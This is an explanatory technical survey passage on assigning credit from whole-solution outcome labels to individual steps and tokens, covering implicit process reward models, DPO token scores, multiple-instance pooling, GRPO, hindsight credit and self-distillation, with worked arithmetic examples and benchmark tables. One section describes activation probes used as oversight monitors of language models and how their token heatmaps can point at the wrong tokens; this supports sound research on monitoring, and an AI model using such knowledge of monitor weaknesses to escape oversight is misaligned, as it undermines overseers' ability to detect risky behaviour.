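Step 2 gets the lowest score in both solutions, although nobody labelled it. The false sum 7 + 5 = 13 gets the highest score, as it did with advantages. An ideal implicit PRM measures a kind of advantage, with the reference model writing the continuations, so its scores don't measure whether a step is correct.

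The formula for q_t gives extra weight to the continuations with the highest totals, so q_t lies between the ordinary average of the totals and the highest one. For given totals, a large β brings q_t close to the average, which is what a soft rollout label estimates. A small β brings it close to the highest total, as with a hard label. Yuan and colleagues argue that a value in between should be more accurate, because hard labels overstate value and soft labels from a weak completer understate it. However, the average is over the model's learned totals, not real outcomes. The identity also holds for any two language models, including badly trained ones, so it isn't evidence that a particular model's step scores are accurate.

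Yuan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. The model chose among finished MATH solutions better than their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd did. Producing Math-Shepherd's rollout labels took 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM, and adding its step labels to the model's training brought no further improvement. These results show that the totals are useful, but they don't test whether the low scores fall on the incorrect steps.

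#### The same reading of preference-trained models

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train chatbots on pairs of replies, uses the same log-ratio score. Its loss is −log σ(r(preferred reply) − r(rejected reply)), where r is that score, so a developer can compute a score for each token from any model trained with DPO.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what those scores represent. If the model has learned the preferences perfectly, each token's score equals

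(reward for the token) + V\*(text after the token) − V\*(text before it),

where V\* is the future reward that the best policy can expect, with a penalty for straying from the reference. This is again an advantage. They also prove that scores of this form can reproduce the preferences generated by any token-level reward. Many different token rewards generate the same preferences, however. If two rewards differ only by the change in some function of the text so far, the difference telescopes, and both rank every pair of complete replies to a prompt identically.

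To test whether the scores find errors in practice, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary about a job offer, changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and "entry level position" to "management position", and compared the token scores. The scores changed mainly at the two altered phrases. They describe this as a qualitative observation that needs a larger study.

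### Why the total does not determine the parts

Suppose an implicit PRM with β = 1 gives a three-step solution a total score of 2, and the answer is right. The predicted probability of a right answer is σ(2) = 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. The following sets of step scores all produce this same probability and loss.

| Step scores | Running totals | Total | Loss | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
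| 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0.13 | step 1 earned the success |
| 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 0.13 | step 3 earned the success |
| 5, −4, 1 | 5, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.13 | step 2 was a serious mistake |

The loss doesn't favour any of them, so this training example can't teach the model which step mattered.

The identity for q_t ties each running total to the solution's possible continuations, but it doesn't determine the step scores here because almost all continuations are unlabelled. The three rows imply different totals for other solutions with the same opening. In the third row, a running total of 5 after step 1 means that some other continuations of step 1 must have totals of 5 or more. In the second row, the continuations of step 1 average out to 0. If the developer had labels for all of those solutions, the totals would determine the step scores. With eight labelled solutions per problem, the model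 can assign the unlabelled continuations whatever totals make its step scores consistent.

In practice a network tends to score similar text similarly, which rules out many arbitrary splits. But the scores may not reflect the quality of the reasoning. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that they may follow formatting or other features that merely correlate with success.

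Some measurements fit this account. *Se-DPO* (2026) reports that the 20% of tokens with the largest scores at earlier points in DPO training have limited overlap with the top 20% at the end. The scores could also change because the model is still learning.

A more direct test is to use the scores on unfinished solutions. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of reward model on the same data. The implicit PRM was roughly as good as an ORM at choosing among finished MATH solutions, but clearly worse in beam search, where the scorer must compare partial solutions. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 100 samples per problem, beam search reached 52.6% with the implicit PRM and 60.7% with the ORM.

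### Training every prefix on the outcome

Gao and colleagues keep the log-ratio but change what they compare with the label. Their method, the implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM), divides the running total by the number of tokens so far and trains this average at every token. The loss pushes the average above a margin m if the solution's answer is right and below −m if it is wrong. It now penalizes the split (0, 0, 2), because the running totals stay at zero until the last step.

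Gao and colleagues measured how well the models locate errors on ProcessBench (F1), and how often they choose a right answer from 4 to 64 samples on two mathematics sets:

| Model | Locating errors: implicit PRM | Locating errors: IPVRM | Choosing answers: implicit PRM | Choosing answers: IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
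| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |

Locating errors improves much more than choosing answers, as the ambiguity would predict, because the total was already adequate for choosing answers. But the improvement is much smaller for the largest model. Q-RM, a reward model with explicit token scores trained on preference pairs, reaches 38.2 and 45.3 on the two Qwen models, nearly the same as IPVRM. Format may also explain part of the gain. The training solutions tag their steps with words such as "ASSESS" and "VERIFY", but ProcessBench solutions do not, and Gao and colleagues attribute some of the older method's weakness to this shift.

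They also tried giving more weight to the loss on early or late tokens. On the 0.6B model, emphasising early tokens raised the ProcessBench score to 40.1, while emphasising late ones lowered it to 37.2. Late emphasis did better for choosing among MATH solutions, scoring 46.5% against 43.1% for early emphasis. A developer who tunes such a model by its success at choosing answers may therefore make it worse at finding errors.

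IPVRM uses the 2021 scheme again, with a log-ratio in place of a scoring head, and learns the same target, which is value under the model that wrote the solutions. That target changes when the model changes. Gao and colleagues state that the outcome label on a prefix records whether one sampled continuation succeeded, not whether the steps in the prefix are correct. A valid step should therefore still get a low score if the model is unlikely to reach a right answer from it. The score also isn't a calibrated probability, partly because Gao and colleagues train on one right and one wrong solution per problem, whatever the true success rate.

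### An answer is wrong if any prefix is wrong

A method can bring step scores closer to correctness by building in an assumption about how errors cause wrong answers. Learnable credit assignment (LCA), the method in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026), assumes that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong.

The assumption turns the task into multiple instance learning, which researchers developed for problems such as finding a tumour in a large microscope image labelled only for whether it contains one. The image is a "bag", its regions are "instances", and the bag is positive if any instance is. In LCA, the bag is a solution and the instances are its prefixes. A prefix is positive if it contains an error, and it stays positive however the solution continues. Labelling prefixes avoids having to decide whether a step that follows validly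 from an earlier error is itself wrong.

The PRM predicts a probability of error p_t for each prefix. A pooling function combines these probabilities into one prediction for the solution, and training compares that prediction with the outcome label.

#### Max pooling and its collapse

The maximum is the obvious pooling function, since one bad prefix makes the solution wrong. When Jia, Fang and colleagues used it, the PRM turned into an ORM. Its predictions on wrong solutions stayed near zero until the last step and then jumped. During training, its ability to locate errors first improved and then collapsed.

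This happens because the last prefix is the entire solution. A model can get the maximum right every time by judging only that prefix, so training doesn't push it to score the earlier ones accurately. Regions of a microscope image don't contain one another in this way, so the shortcut is specific to text that a model reads from left to right.

#### Softmax-weighted pooling

LCA replaces the maximum with a weighted average in which prefixes with a higher predicted probability of error get more weight:

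pooled prediction = Σ w_t · p_t, where w_t = e^(p_t/α) / Σ_j e^(p_j/α).

The temperature α controls how much extra weight the highest predictions get. The pooled prediction approaches the maximum as α approaches 0, and the plain average as α grows. If the PRM predicts 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 for solution A, the pooled prediction is 0.87 with α = 0.1 and 0.71 with α = 1, compared with a maximum of 0.90 and a plain average of 0.60.

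Consider a ten-step solution with a wrong answer, whose first error is at step 6. The pooled prediction should be close to 1. Three patterns of prefix predictions compare as follows:

| Prefix predictions | Maximum | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for steps 1–5, 1 for steps 6–10 (the truth) | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.73 |
| 0 for steps 1–9, 1 for step 10 (an ORM) | 1 | 0.9996 | 0.23 |
| 1 for every step | 1 | 1 | 1 |

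With α = 1, the ORM pattern fits badly, so training moves away from it. But the true pattern also fits poorly, and the model can reduce its loss on this solution by marking sound steps as errors. Only correct solutions with similar openings counteract this. With α = 0.1, both patterns fit almost perfectly, and the difference between them is too small to guide training much.

Jia, Fang and colleagues prove that for a small enough α, only the true prefix labels minimise the expected loss. The proof assumes that sound prefixes don't appear in wrong solutions overwhelmingly more often than in right ones. This assumption fails for a sound first step on a problem that the generator never solves, because every generated solution containing that step is wrong. Rollouts mislabel such steps too. The theorem also describes the best possible model given unlimited data, and doesn't guarantee that training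 will find it.

Training can go wrong if an early guess reinforces itself. When the model raises its prediction for one prefix, that prefix gains weight, so its prediction rises by more in the next update. To prevent this, Jia, Fang and colleagues treat the weights as constants when computing each update. In a controlled comparison, this raised the ProcessBench average from 62.5 to 64.3.

#### Results

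For their main comparison, Jia, Fang and colleagues took the 445,000 solutions in the Math-Shepherd dataset, discarded the step labels and kept the outcomes. They used several methods to train models from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and tested the models on ProcessBench. PQM, the strongest competing method, trains a PRM to rank steps by value and uses rollouts to estimate where the first error is.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
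|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCA | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
| PQM | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| Implicit PRM | 45.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 32.5 |
| OmegaPRM | 44.8 | 37.1 | 22.9 | 18.4 | 30.8 |
| SCAN | 60.6 | 33.9 | 15.0 | 6.8 | 29.1 |
| Math-Shepherd labels | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |

LCA has the best average even though it uses no rollouts and trains without step labels. On a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, its lead is wider, at 37.6 against 30.9 for the implicit PRM.

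LCA's lead on the 7B model is less secure. Outcome labels can't be used to determine which α works best for locating errors, so Jia, Fang and colleagues chose it by testing 20 values on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which has human step labels. They chose the score thresholds for PQM, OmegaPRM and the implicit PRM on the same part, so those methods also benefited somewhat from step labels. On the other three parts, LCA averages 37.3 and PQM 36.2, but PQM scores higher on both olympiad sets. The best α was 1.0 here but 0.2 and 0.03 on other data, so anyone applying LCA to a new domain will probably need some step labels to choose it.

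Ding and colleagues reported an average of 59.1 for SCAN, twice the 29.1 it gets here. They generated their own solutions and used newer completers, whereas the retrained version cleans labels on the old Math-Shepherd solutions with rollouts from MetaMath-Llemma-7B. The table therefore compares methods on one old dataset, and it doesn't show that LCA would beat SCAN for a developer who can generate better data. Jia, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that PRMs trained on human step labels also do much better.

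#### How clean the whole-solution labels are

Solution B violates LCA's central assumption. Its answer is right, so training on it lowers the predicted probability of error for "20 − 12 = 7", while training on solution A raises it. The prediction for that step therefore depends on how often the generator reaches the right answer after the error, as value does.

To measure performance without this problem, Jia, Fang and colleagues built whole-solution labels from PRM800K. They marked a solution wrong if human labellers had found any error in it, and discarded the error's location. A 4-billion-parameter PRM trained with LCA on 30,000 such solutions averaged 64.3 on ProcessBench, close to the score of one trained on the full step labels. In a similar test on questions from 14 fields, including law and health, a PRM trained with LCA scored 46.0 and one trained on step labels scored 49.5.

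These are the most encouraging results for inferring step scores from coarse ones. If a label reliably records whether a solution contains an error, pooling can recover most of the benefit of also labeling where the error is. But to produce such a label, someone must check the reasoning, because comparing the final answer with an answer key doesn't show whether the steps are correct.

A further test replaced up to 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones still marked correct. The average fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. The replacements simulate lucky answers, but a real generator may repeatedly reach right answers through the same kind of flawed step, and those errors would be harder to average out. The ProcessBench experts also found flaws in far more than 20% of the olympiad solutions that had right answers.

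### Steps that break a solution and steps that repair it

Instead of pooling separate predictions, a model can describe how one step's error carries over to the next. Zhang, Shan and colleagues have their model predict h_t, the probability that step t makes the first fatal error, given that the steps before it were sound. The probability that the solution is still sound after step t is then

S_t = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_t),

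and S_T is the predicted probability of a right answer. Lightman and colleagues used the same product to rank finished solutions, but here it enters the training loss.

The product rule has the same ambiguity as the sum. Error probabilities of (0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5) both give S_T = 0.5, so they can't be distinguished from the outcome alone. Zhang, Shan and colleagues resolve this by adding a loss for the position of the first error, and they take that position from Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. Their method is therefore only partly outcome-supervised, and it can inherit the errors in those labels.

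A product of this kind can only fall, which doesn't suit models that correct themselves. Gan and colleagues' method, reasoning-state propagation, adds the possibility of repair. With a_t as the probability that step t breaks a sound solution and b_t as the probability that it repairs a broken one, the probability that the solution is sound becomes

G_t = G_(t−1) × (1 − a_t) + (1 − G_(t−1)) × b_t.

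If b_t is always zero, this reduces to the product above. Suppose a solution to Ana's problem has the steps "4 × 3 = 12", "20 − 12 = 7", and "no, that is 8", and G is 0.98 after the first step. If the second step has a break probability of 0.9 and no chance of repair, G falls to 0.10. If the third step has a repair probability of 0.9 and a break probability of 0.02, G rises to 0.91.

The final G depends on every earlier break and repair, so the outcome loss adjusts every step. When Gan and colleagues blocked the outcome loss from adjusting the earlier steps, the ProcessBench score fell from 65.8 to 61.8 and beam search accuracy fell by 6.7 points. Setting all repair probabilities to zero lowered the ProcessBench score by 1.3 points and beam search accuracy by 3.3 points.

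The full model also trains on human step labels. Without them, it located errors much less well but chose among finished solutions almost as accurately (74.2% instead of 74.4%). As with IPVRM, coarse labels are nearly enough for judging whole answers but much less adequate for locating errors. The outcome loss also creates an ambiguity when a solution contains an error but still reaches the right answer, because it rewards the model for finding a repair somewhere. In solution B the only candidate is 7 + 5 = 13, so the model could learn to treat a second error as a correction. The human labels don't help much with this, because PRM800K's labellers usually stopped at the first error.

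### Activation probes read one token at a time

Activation probes, a different kind of oversight model, also convert whole-text labels into token scores. A probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes internally at each token. Developers train probes to detect properties of a whole text, such as whether a conversation involves high stakes. The probe scores each token, and a pooling rule combines these scores into one to compare with the label.

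*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares several pooling rules on activations from Llama-3.3-70B, including the mean, the maximum, the last token's score, the highest average over a sliding window, and a softmax-weighted sum with a temperature. The softmax rule has the same form as LCA's but uses raw scores instead of probabilities.

An attention probe learns the weights separately from the scores. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a small network first converts the activations at token j into a vector y_j. Each "head" of the probe then has two learned vectors, q and v, and computes

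Σ w_j · (v · y_j), where w_j = e^(q · y_j) / Σ_i e^(q · y_i).

The vector q determines each token's weight, and v determines whether the token raises or lowers the probe's output. The probe adds up the results from all its heads.

Once the probe is trained, a developer can colour each token by its score to see which tokens triggered the probe. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with mean pooling, where the text's score is the average of its token scores. With an attention probe, a token's contribution is its weight times its score. A token with a score of 4 and a weight of 0.01 contributes 0.04, while one with a score of 1 and a weight of 0.6 contributes 0.6, so colouring by score alone would highlight the wrong token.

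The training label constrains only the pooled score, as with implicit PRMs. A simple probe has much less freedom to shift scores between tokens, because it applies the same few weights at every token and can't change the activations. But the activations at one token also carry information about the text before it. A full stop can get a high score because of a threat made two sentences earlier, in which case the probe classifies the text correctly but the heatmap highlights the wrong token. To find out how often this happens, a developer needs some texts in which a person has marked the relevant words.

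## Spreading one reward over tokens and turns during reinforcement learning

Outcome labels can also train the generator directly, without an oversight model. The reinforcement learning algorithm then converts the single reward for a whole attempt into a change in the probability of each token.

### The default: equal credit for every token

Many developers leave the reward undivided. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of attempts at one problem, grades them, and gives every token of attempt i the same credit:

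A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

GRPO papers call this number an advantage too, but it comes from comparing whole attempts, whereas a step's advantage is the change in value at that step.

If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token of the successful attempt gets +1.73, and every token of the others gets −0.58. Suppose the group includes both solutions to Ana's problem, A (12, 7, 12) and B (12, 7, 13), where 13 is the right answer. The false step "20 − 12 = 7" gets +1.73 in B and −0.58 in A, which is a net push towards repeating it.

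Larger samples correct this. Suppose that after step 1 the model writes 7 in 15% of its attempts and 8 in the rest, and that it goes on to succeed 25% of the time after 7 and 98.5% of the time after 8. (Together these give the value of 0.875 after step 1 used earlier.) The model solves the problem 75% of the time overall, so in a large group each right answer earns +0.577 and each wrong one −1.732. The average credits are

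for 7: 0.25 × 0.577 − 0.75 × 1.732 = −1.15

for 8: 0.985 × 0.577 − 0.015 × 1.732 = +0.54.

The false step becomes less likely on average, although a quarter of its appearances receive positive credit. Credit shared by all the options at one point cancels out, because their probabilities must sum to 1. In the long run, uniform credit therefore favours tokens that lead to higher expected reward, and tokens that make no difference to it get no net update.

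However, this credit is noisy. In this example, the credit for 7 varies by about 1 either way between attempts, while a token that raises the chance of success by one percentage point gains only 0.02 in average credit. Detecting such an effect would take thousands of attempts that pass through the same point. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, puts solutions to hard competition problems at 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens, and agents' runs at 10 to more than 100 turns. If a run fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, dozens of sound actions after it get the same penalty.

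Some errors don't average out. If a flawed shortcut reaches the right answer more often than a sound but harder derivation, training favours the shortcut, and more samples make this more certain. Groups in which every attempt fails also contribute nothing, however many there are.

### Predictions and fresh continuations

RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019, before language models used such methods, introduced return decomposition. It trains a network g to predict the final reward from the attempt so far, and credits each step with the change in the prediction:

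credit(t) = g(t) − g(t − 1).

If g predicts accurately, Ana's steps get the advantages calculated earlier, including −0.625 for the false subtraction. Cobbe and colleagues' token-level verifier could serve as g. The method assumes that the network can judge the current model's unfinished work. Mistakes in the intermediate predictions move credit from one step to another without changing the total, so a developer who checks only totals won't notice them.

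VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, avoids a learned predictor by estimating the value at each point from K rollouts of the current model:

credit(t) = (successes after step t) / K − (successes after step t − 1) / K.

The estimate is right on average, but the rollouts are expensive, as Singh and colleagues found.

Resampling also assumes that the developer can restore the intermediate state. Zhang proves that comparing two actions from the same restored state gives an unbiased estimate of the difference in their effects, if the same model continues from both under the same conditions and the same grader scores the results. For a mathematical solution, feeding the earlier text back into the model roughly restores the state. For an agent, the developer must also restore the files, web pages and anything else that affects what happens next.

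A written log can't always replace the restored state. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, following a cue that the log omits, and always succeeds. Button 1 might always work and button 0 only when the cue favours it, or the reverse. The log would look the same either way, so no method that uses only the log can determine which button deserves more credit.

### Hindsight credit

Hindsight credit assignment works backwards from the outcome. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, write its ideal target as the ratio

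h(token | text so far, outcome) / π(token | text so far),

where π is the model's usual probability for the token and h is its probability among the attempts that end in the given outcome. In the example, the model writes 7 in 15% of all attempts but in only 4.3% of the successful ones, a ratio of 0.29. For 8 the ratio is 1.13. A success should therefore make 8 more likely and 7 less likely, even in the lucky attempt that contains the 7.

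Estimating h would require rollouts from alternative tokens or a separately trained model, so He and colleagues use the ratio only as a guide. They prove that, on average, learning the outcome can't shift the next-token probabilities by more than the token's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what to write next. A token that the model is almost sure to write can therefore carry little credit.

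In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained only on selected tokens from successful attempts. Training on low-entropy tokens took about 5.5 times as many steps as training on high-entropy tokens to reach the same accuracy on competition problems. But entropy gives only an upper limit on the credit a token deserves. A model may be uncertain merely because two phrases mean the same thing, in which case neither choice deserves credit.

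### Implicit rewards for tokens and turns

PRIME (Cui et al., 2025) uses an implicit PRM, of the kind Yuan et al. proposed, to reward each token with its log-ratio score, β · log(π / π_ref). It keeps training the PRM on outcome labels for new attempts, so the PRM adapts as the generator changes. The method assumes that each token's score is meaningful, although the outcome labels constrain only the sum of the scores.

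Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapt the idea to agents under the name iStar. They compute one log-ratio for each whole turn, meaning the agent's reasoning and the action that follows it, and use the previous version of the agent as the reference. The PRM learns from pairs of better and worse runs with the DPO loss. The credit for a turn is

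A(run) + α · A(turn),

where A(run) is the usual GRPO credit and A(turn) compares the turn's reward with those of all turns in the group.

They also tested token-level rewards in the same system, on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle:

| Rewards | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Outcome and token-level | 82.0% | 89.1% |
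| Outcome and turn-level | 89.1% | 93.0% |

Each of these figures comes from a single training run. Over three runs, iStar averaged 86.5% on WebShop and PRIME averaged 81.5%, which suggests that the difference is real but somewhat smaller. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in token-level rewards over long runs. The ambiguity of implicit rewards may also contribute. A turn's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so errors in how the PRM divides a turn's score among its tokens cancel in the sum.

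### Attribution and step penalties

A developer who already has a reward model can look for the tokens that affected its score. One approach divides the reward among tokens in proportion to the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the internal calculation. This assumes that tokens with more attention matter more to the result.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, measure influence by replacing a token with a blank one:

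influence(token) = R(text) − R(text with the token blanked).

Doing this for every token would be slow, so they approximate all the influences with one gradient calculation, assuming that the score changes roughly in a straight line between the token and the blank. They then spread a PRM's step score R_s over the tokens of the step:

reward(token) = R_s + η · w · R_s,

where w is the token's share of the total influence in the step, ignoring signs, and η is 0.5. In a step that scores −1, a token with 60% of the influence gets −1.3, while one with 5% gets −1.025. The heavily penalised token may even have raised the step's score, because w does not distinguish helpful from harmful influence. A signed version performed worse.

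On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding these rewards to GRPO raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 48.0% to 53.8%. The GRPO baseline used no PRM, so some of this gain may come from the step scores themselves rather than from dividing them among tokens. Influence also explains only the PRM's score. If the PRM scores a step wrongly, the method may reward or penalise the tokens that caused the error, and it has no way to detect the mistake.

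All of these methods reward value, or a reward model's estimate, so a wrong step that usually leads to success can still earn full credit. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model identify the wrong steps and subtracts a fixed penalty from their tokens. With the paper's example weights, each token in a solution with a right answer gets 2 points, minus 1 if it belongs to a wrong step. In solution B, each token of "20 − 12 = 7" would get 1 point and each token of the sound first step would get 2, if the language model catches the error.

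### Self-distillation

On-policy self-distillation needs neither rollouts nor a separate PRM. The generator writes an attempt, and then a copy of the same model processes the attempt again with extra information in its prompt, such as the right answer, a worked solution, or a critique. The score of each token is the change in its log-probability:

d(token) = log π(token | text so far, extra information) − log π(token | text so far).

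Researchers call the model that generates the text the student and the copy that has the answer in its prompt the teacher. If the student gives the token "7" a probability of 15% and the teacher, whose prompt includes the answer 13, gives it 3%, the token's score is log(0.03/0.15) = −1.61.

Two methods from early 2026, OPSD and SDPO, train the student to match the teacher's probabilities at every token of the attempt. Other methods add the score to GRPO's credit or use it as a weight. When the extra information is a solution or critique, the teacher provides a signal even if every attempt in the group fails, whereas GRPO provides none in that case.

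#### When a change in likelihood measures value

Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, explain when such a score would be justified. Let q₁(token) be the probability of a token among attempts that will succeed, and q₀(token) its probability among attempts that will fail. By Bayes' rule,

q₁(token) = π(token) × P(success after the token) / P(success before it),

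and the same holds for q₀ with failure in place of success. Dividing one by the other cancels π(token), and taking logarithms gives

log(q₁ / q₀) = logit P(success after the token) − logit P(success before it),

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The logit rises with p, so this score ranks the possible next tokens by value. In Ana's problem, q₁(7) is 0.15 × 0.25 / 0.875 = 0.043 and q₀(7) is 0.15 × 0.75 / 0.125 = 0.90. The score for 7 is −3.04, and the same calculation gives +2.26 for 8.

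The identity holds only if q₁ and q₀ describe the same model's successes and failures. Developers don't have these distributions, so they approximate them by changing the prompt. A common method compares the token's probability given a helpful critique with its probability given a misleading one. But adding a helpful critique doesn't make the model write as it does when it succeeds without one. The two critiques can also differ in length, format and the numbers they reveal, any of which can change the token probabilities. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the helpful critiques hid some numbers and often included formatting advice, while the misleading ones stated their wrong values.

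A score that compares the informed teacher with the uninformed student can never be positive when averaged over the tokens the student is likely to write, because the student's own probabilities fit its own writing best. Nguyen and colleagues measured an average of −0.033 per token for correct attempts and −0.050 for incorrect ones. Correct attempts scored higher, but a developer who judged attempts only by the sign of their average score would penalise both kinds.

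#### Competition problems and biology questions

Nguyen and colleagues averaged the score over each attempt to test whether it tracks success. Exact advantages add up over an attempt to the outcome minus the starting value, so with them every right attempt at a problem would have a higher average than every wrong one.

They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems. Another model wrote a helpful and a misleading critique of each attempt. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.505, compared with 0.5 for random scoring. After they adjusted for length, it fell to 0.474.

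The critiques came from a judge that had read the attempt, so the score might have reflected how well the attempt matched a description of itself. Using critiques of other attempts at the same problem removed this dependence, but the AUCs were still only 0.512 and 0.416. An external judge with the same inputs picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the inputs contained the relevant information, but the token probabilities didn't reflect it.

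Training on the token score greatly reduced performance. GRPO with outcome rewards alone reached 64.2%, while five versions that added the token score in different ways reached 24.2% to 33.9%. Even for the best of the five, the 95% confidence interval for the drop was 18 to 43 points. In a separate analysis, 57% to 71% of the token credit, in absolute value, fell on the 10% of tokens where the model was most uncertain. Under the entropy bound, these tokens could carry the most credit, but here the score did not track success.

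The same check gave good results on multiple-choice biology questions. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO, using only the correct answer as extra information. With the model's long "thinking" mode off, the AUC was 0.924, and accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose from 31.5% to 58.3%. With thinking on, the AUC was 0.813, and accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.3%.

They conclude that developers should check a score against outcomes before training on it. That is sensible, but the two experiments differ in model, task, score and extra information, so they don't show that a higher AUC caused the better result. The test is also easier to pass on multiple-choice questions. A teacher whose prompt contains the right option will assign it a high probability, so the score on the final choice alone may separate right attempts from wrong ones, even if the scores on the reasoning are barely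 informative.

#### Reported successes

Nguyen and colleagues also list successes by other groups. OPPO, SC-GRPO and CAST use the teacher's probabilities to adjust outcome-based credit, and OPPO improved results in mathematics. Purified OPSD subtracts the effect of showing the teacher a solution without the question. VPD trains the teacher alongside the student and outperformed outcome-only training on science and code. PMD improved on SDPO by giving the teacher a memory of useful procedures.

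Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Experience Twice*, report gains on agent tasks. Their method, ORSD, has the model compare eight attempts at a task and write several sets of criteria for a good attempt. A verifier checks every attempt against them, and the method keeps the set that agrees best with the actual rewards. The credit for a token is then

A(run) + 0.01 × (change in the token's log-probability when the prompt includes the criteria).

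On household tasks in a text simulator, ORSD beat GRPO by 12.1 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 3.4 points with a 4-billion-parameter one. On WebShop, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate was 10.9 points higher with ORSD than with GRPO.

Keeping the outcome reward can't fully explain these successes, since the five failed versions on AIME kept it too. Unlike them, ORSD checks its extra information against outcomes before using it. Its token term is also small. In three of the five AIME versions, the token term could reach 0.5 in either direction, while the outcome term ranged from −1 to 1.

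#### Less noise, but a worse direction

The biology experiment lacked an outcome-only comparison. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on questions from the same dataset, again with Qwen3-8B, but gave the teacher a successful attempt as extra information. SDPO raised biology accuracy from 30.5% to 52.5%, and GRPO raised it to 51.0%. On four other domains that the models hadn't trained on, average accuracy fell by 12.8 points with SDPO and rose by 1.2 points with GRPO.

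A similar problem appeared in coding. SDPO's original coding evaluation used the same problems for training and testing, and held back only some of the test cases. When Adhinarta and colleagues held out whole problems, SDPO lowered accuracy on them by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points for three models, while GRPO raised it by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points.

They then measured the cosine similarity between each method's update and an estimate of the update that would most increase reward on held-out problems. Cosine similarity runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). In mathematics with Qwen3-8B, GRPO scored +0.12, and six versions of OPSD scored between −0.17 and −0.16. With Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the differences were too small to resolve.

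However, the self-distillation updates were much more consistent. Their noise was at most 0.05, compared with 1.97 to 4.11 for GRPO, where 0 means no variation between runs. More samples reduce GRPO's noise, but they can't correct an update that consistently points in the wrong direction.

OPSD nonetheless improved accuracy when the student answered without thinking mode. Adhinarta and colleagues traced the gain to the teacher's use of thinking mode rather than to the worked solution in its prompt. These are the Qwen3-8B results on three mathematics contests, with the student's thinking mode off:

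| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Thinking teacher with the problem's solution | 33.1% |
| Thinking teacher with another problem's solution | 33.2% |
| Thinking teacher with no solution | 44.6% |
| Non-thinking teacher with the problem's solution | 19.5% |

The student had learned to write long reasoning even with thinking mode off. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) found the same pattern. Removing the solution from the teacher's prompt improved the student by 15.2 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 8.6 points with an 8-billion-parameter model.

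#### Finding the error before scoring it

Qiu and Agarwal also found that seeing the worked solution raised the teacher's success rate from 1.1% to 64.2% on problems that the 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 12 screening attempts. The solution also helped the teacher recover from errors in the student's work. But when they asked teachers of three sizes whether a partial solution was correct so far, the teachers flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the partial solutions that contained an error, even with the worked solution in the prompt. A teacher can apparently reach the right answer by following the worked solution, without identifying where the student went wrong.

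*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) trains on the teacher's probabilities throughout a successful attempt, but only on an opening portion of a failed one, because the teacher's guidance may get worse the further it follows a flawed solution.

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, argue that a teacher has to look for an error before scoring it. They marked errors in failed attempts at logic puzzles and mathematics problems, then measured how much the teacher's probabilities shifted just after the first error, compared with correct passages in the same attempt. When the teacher, Qwen3-1.7B, had a reference solution in its prompt, the shift was between −0.17 and +0.14 standard deviations across three sets of problems, so errors had little effect on its probabilities. When the prompt instead contained a critique by GPT-5.2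 that quoted the wrong sentence and explained the mistake, the shift was between +0.75 and +0.99.

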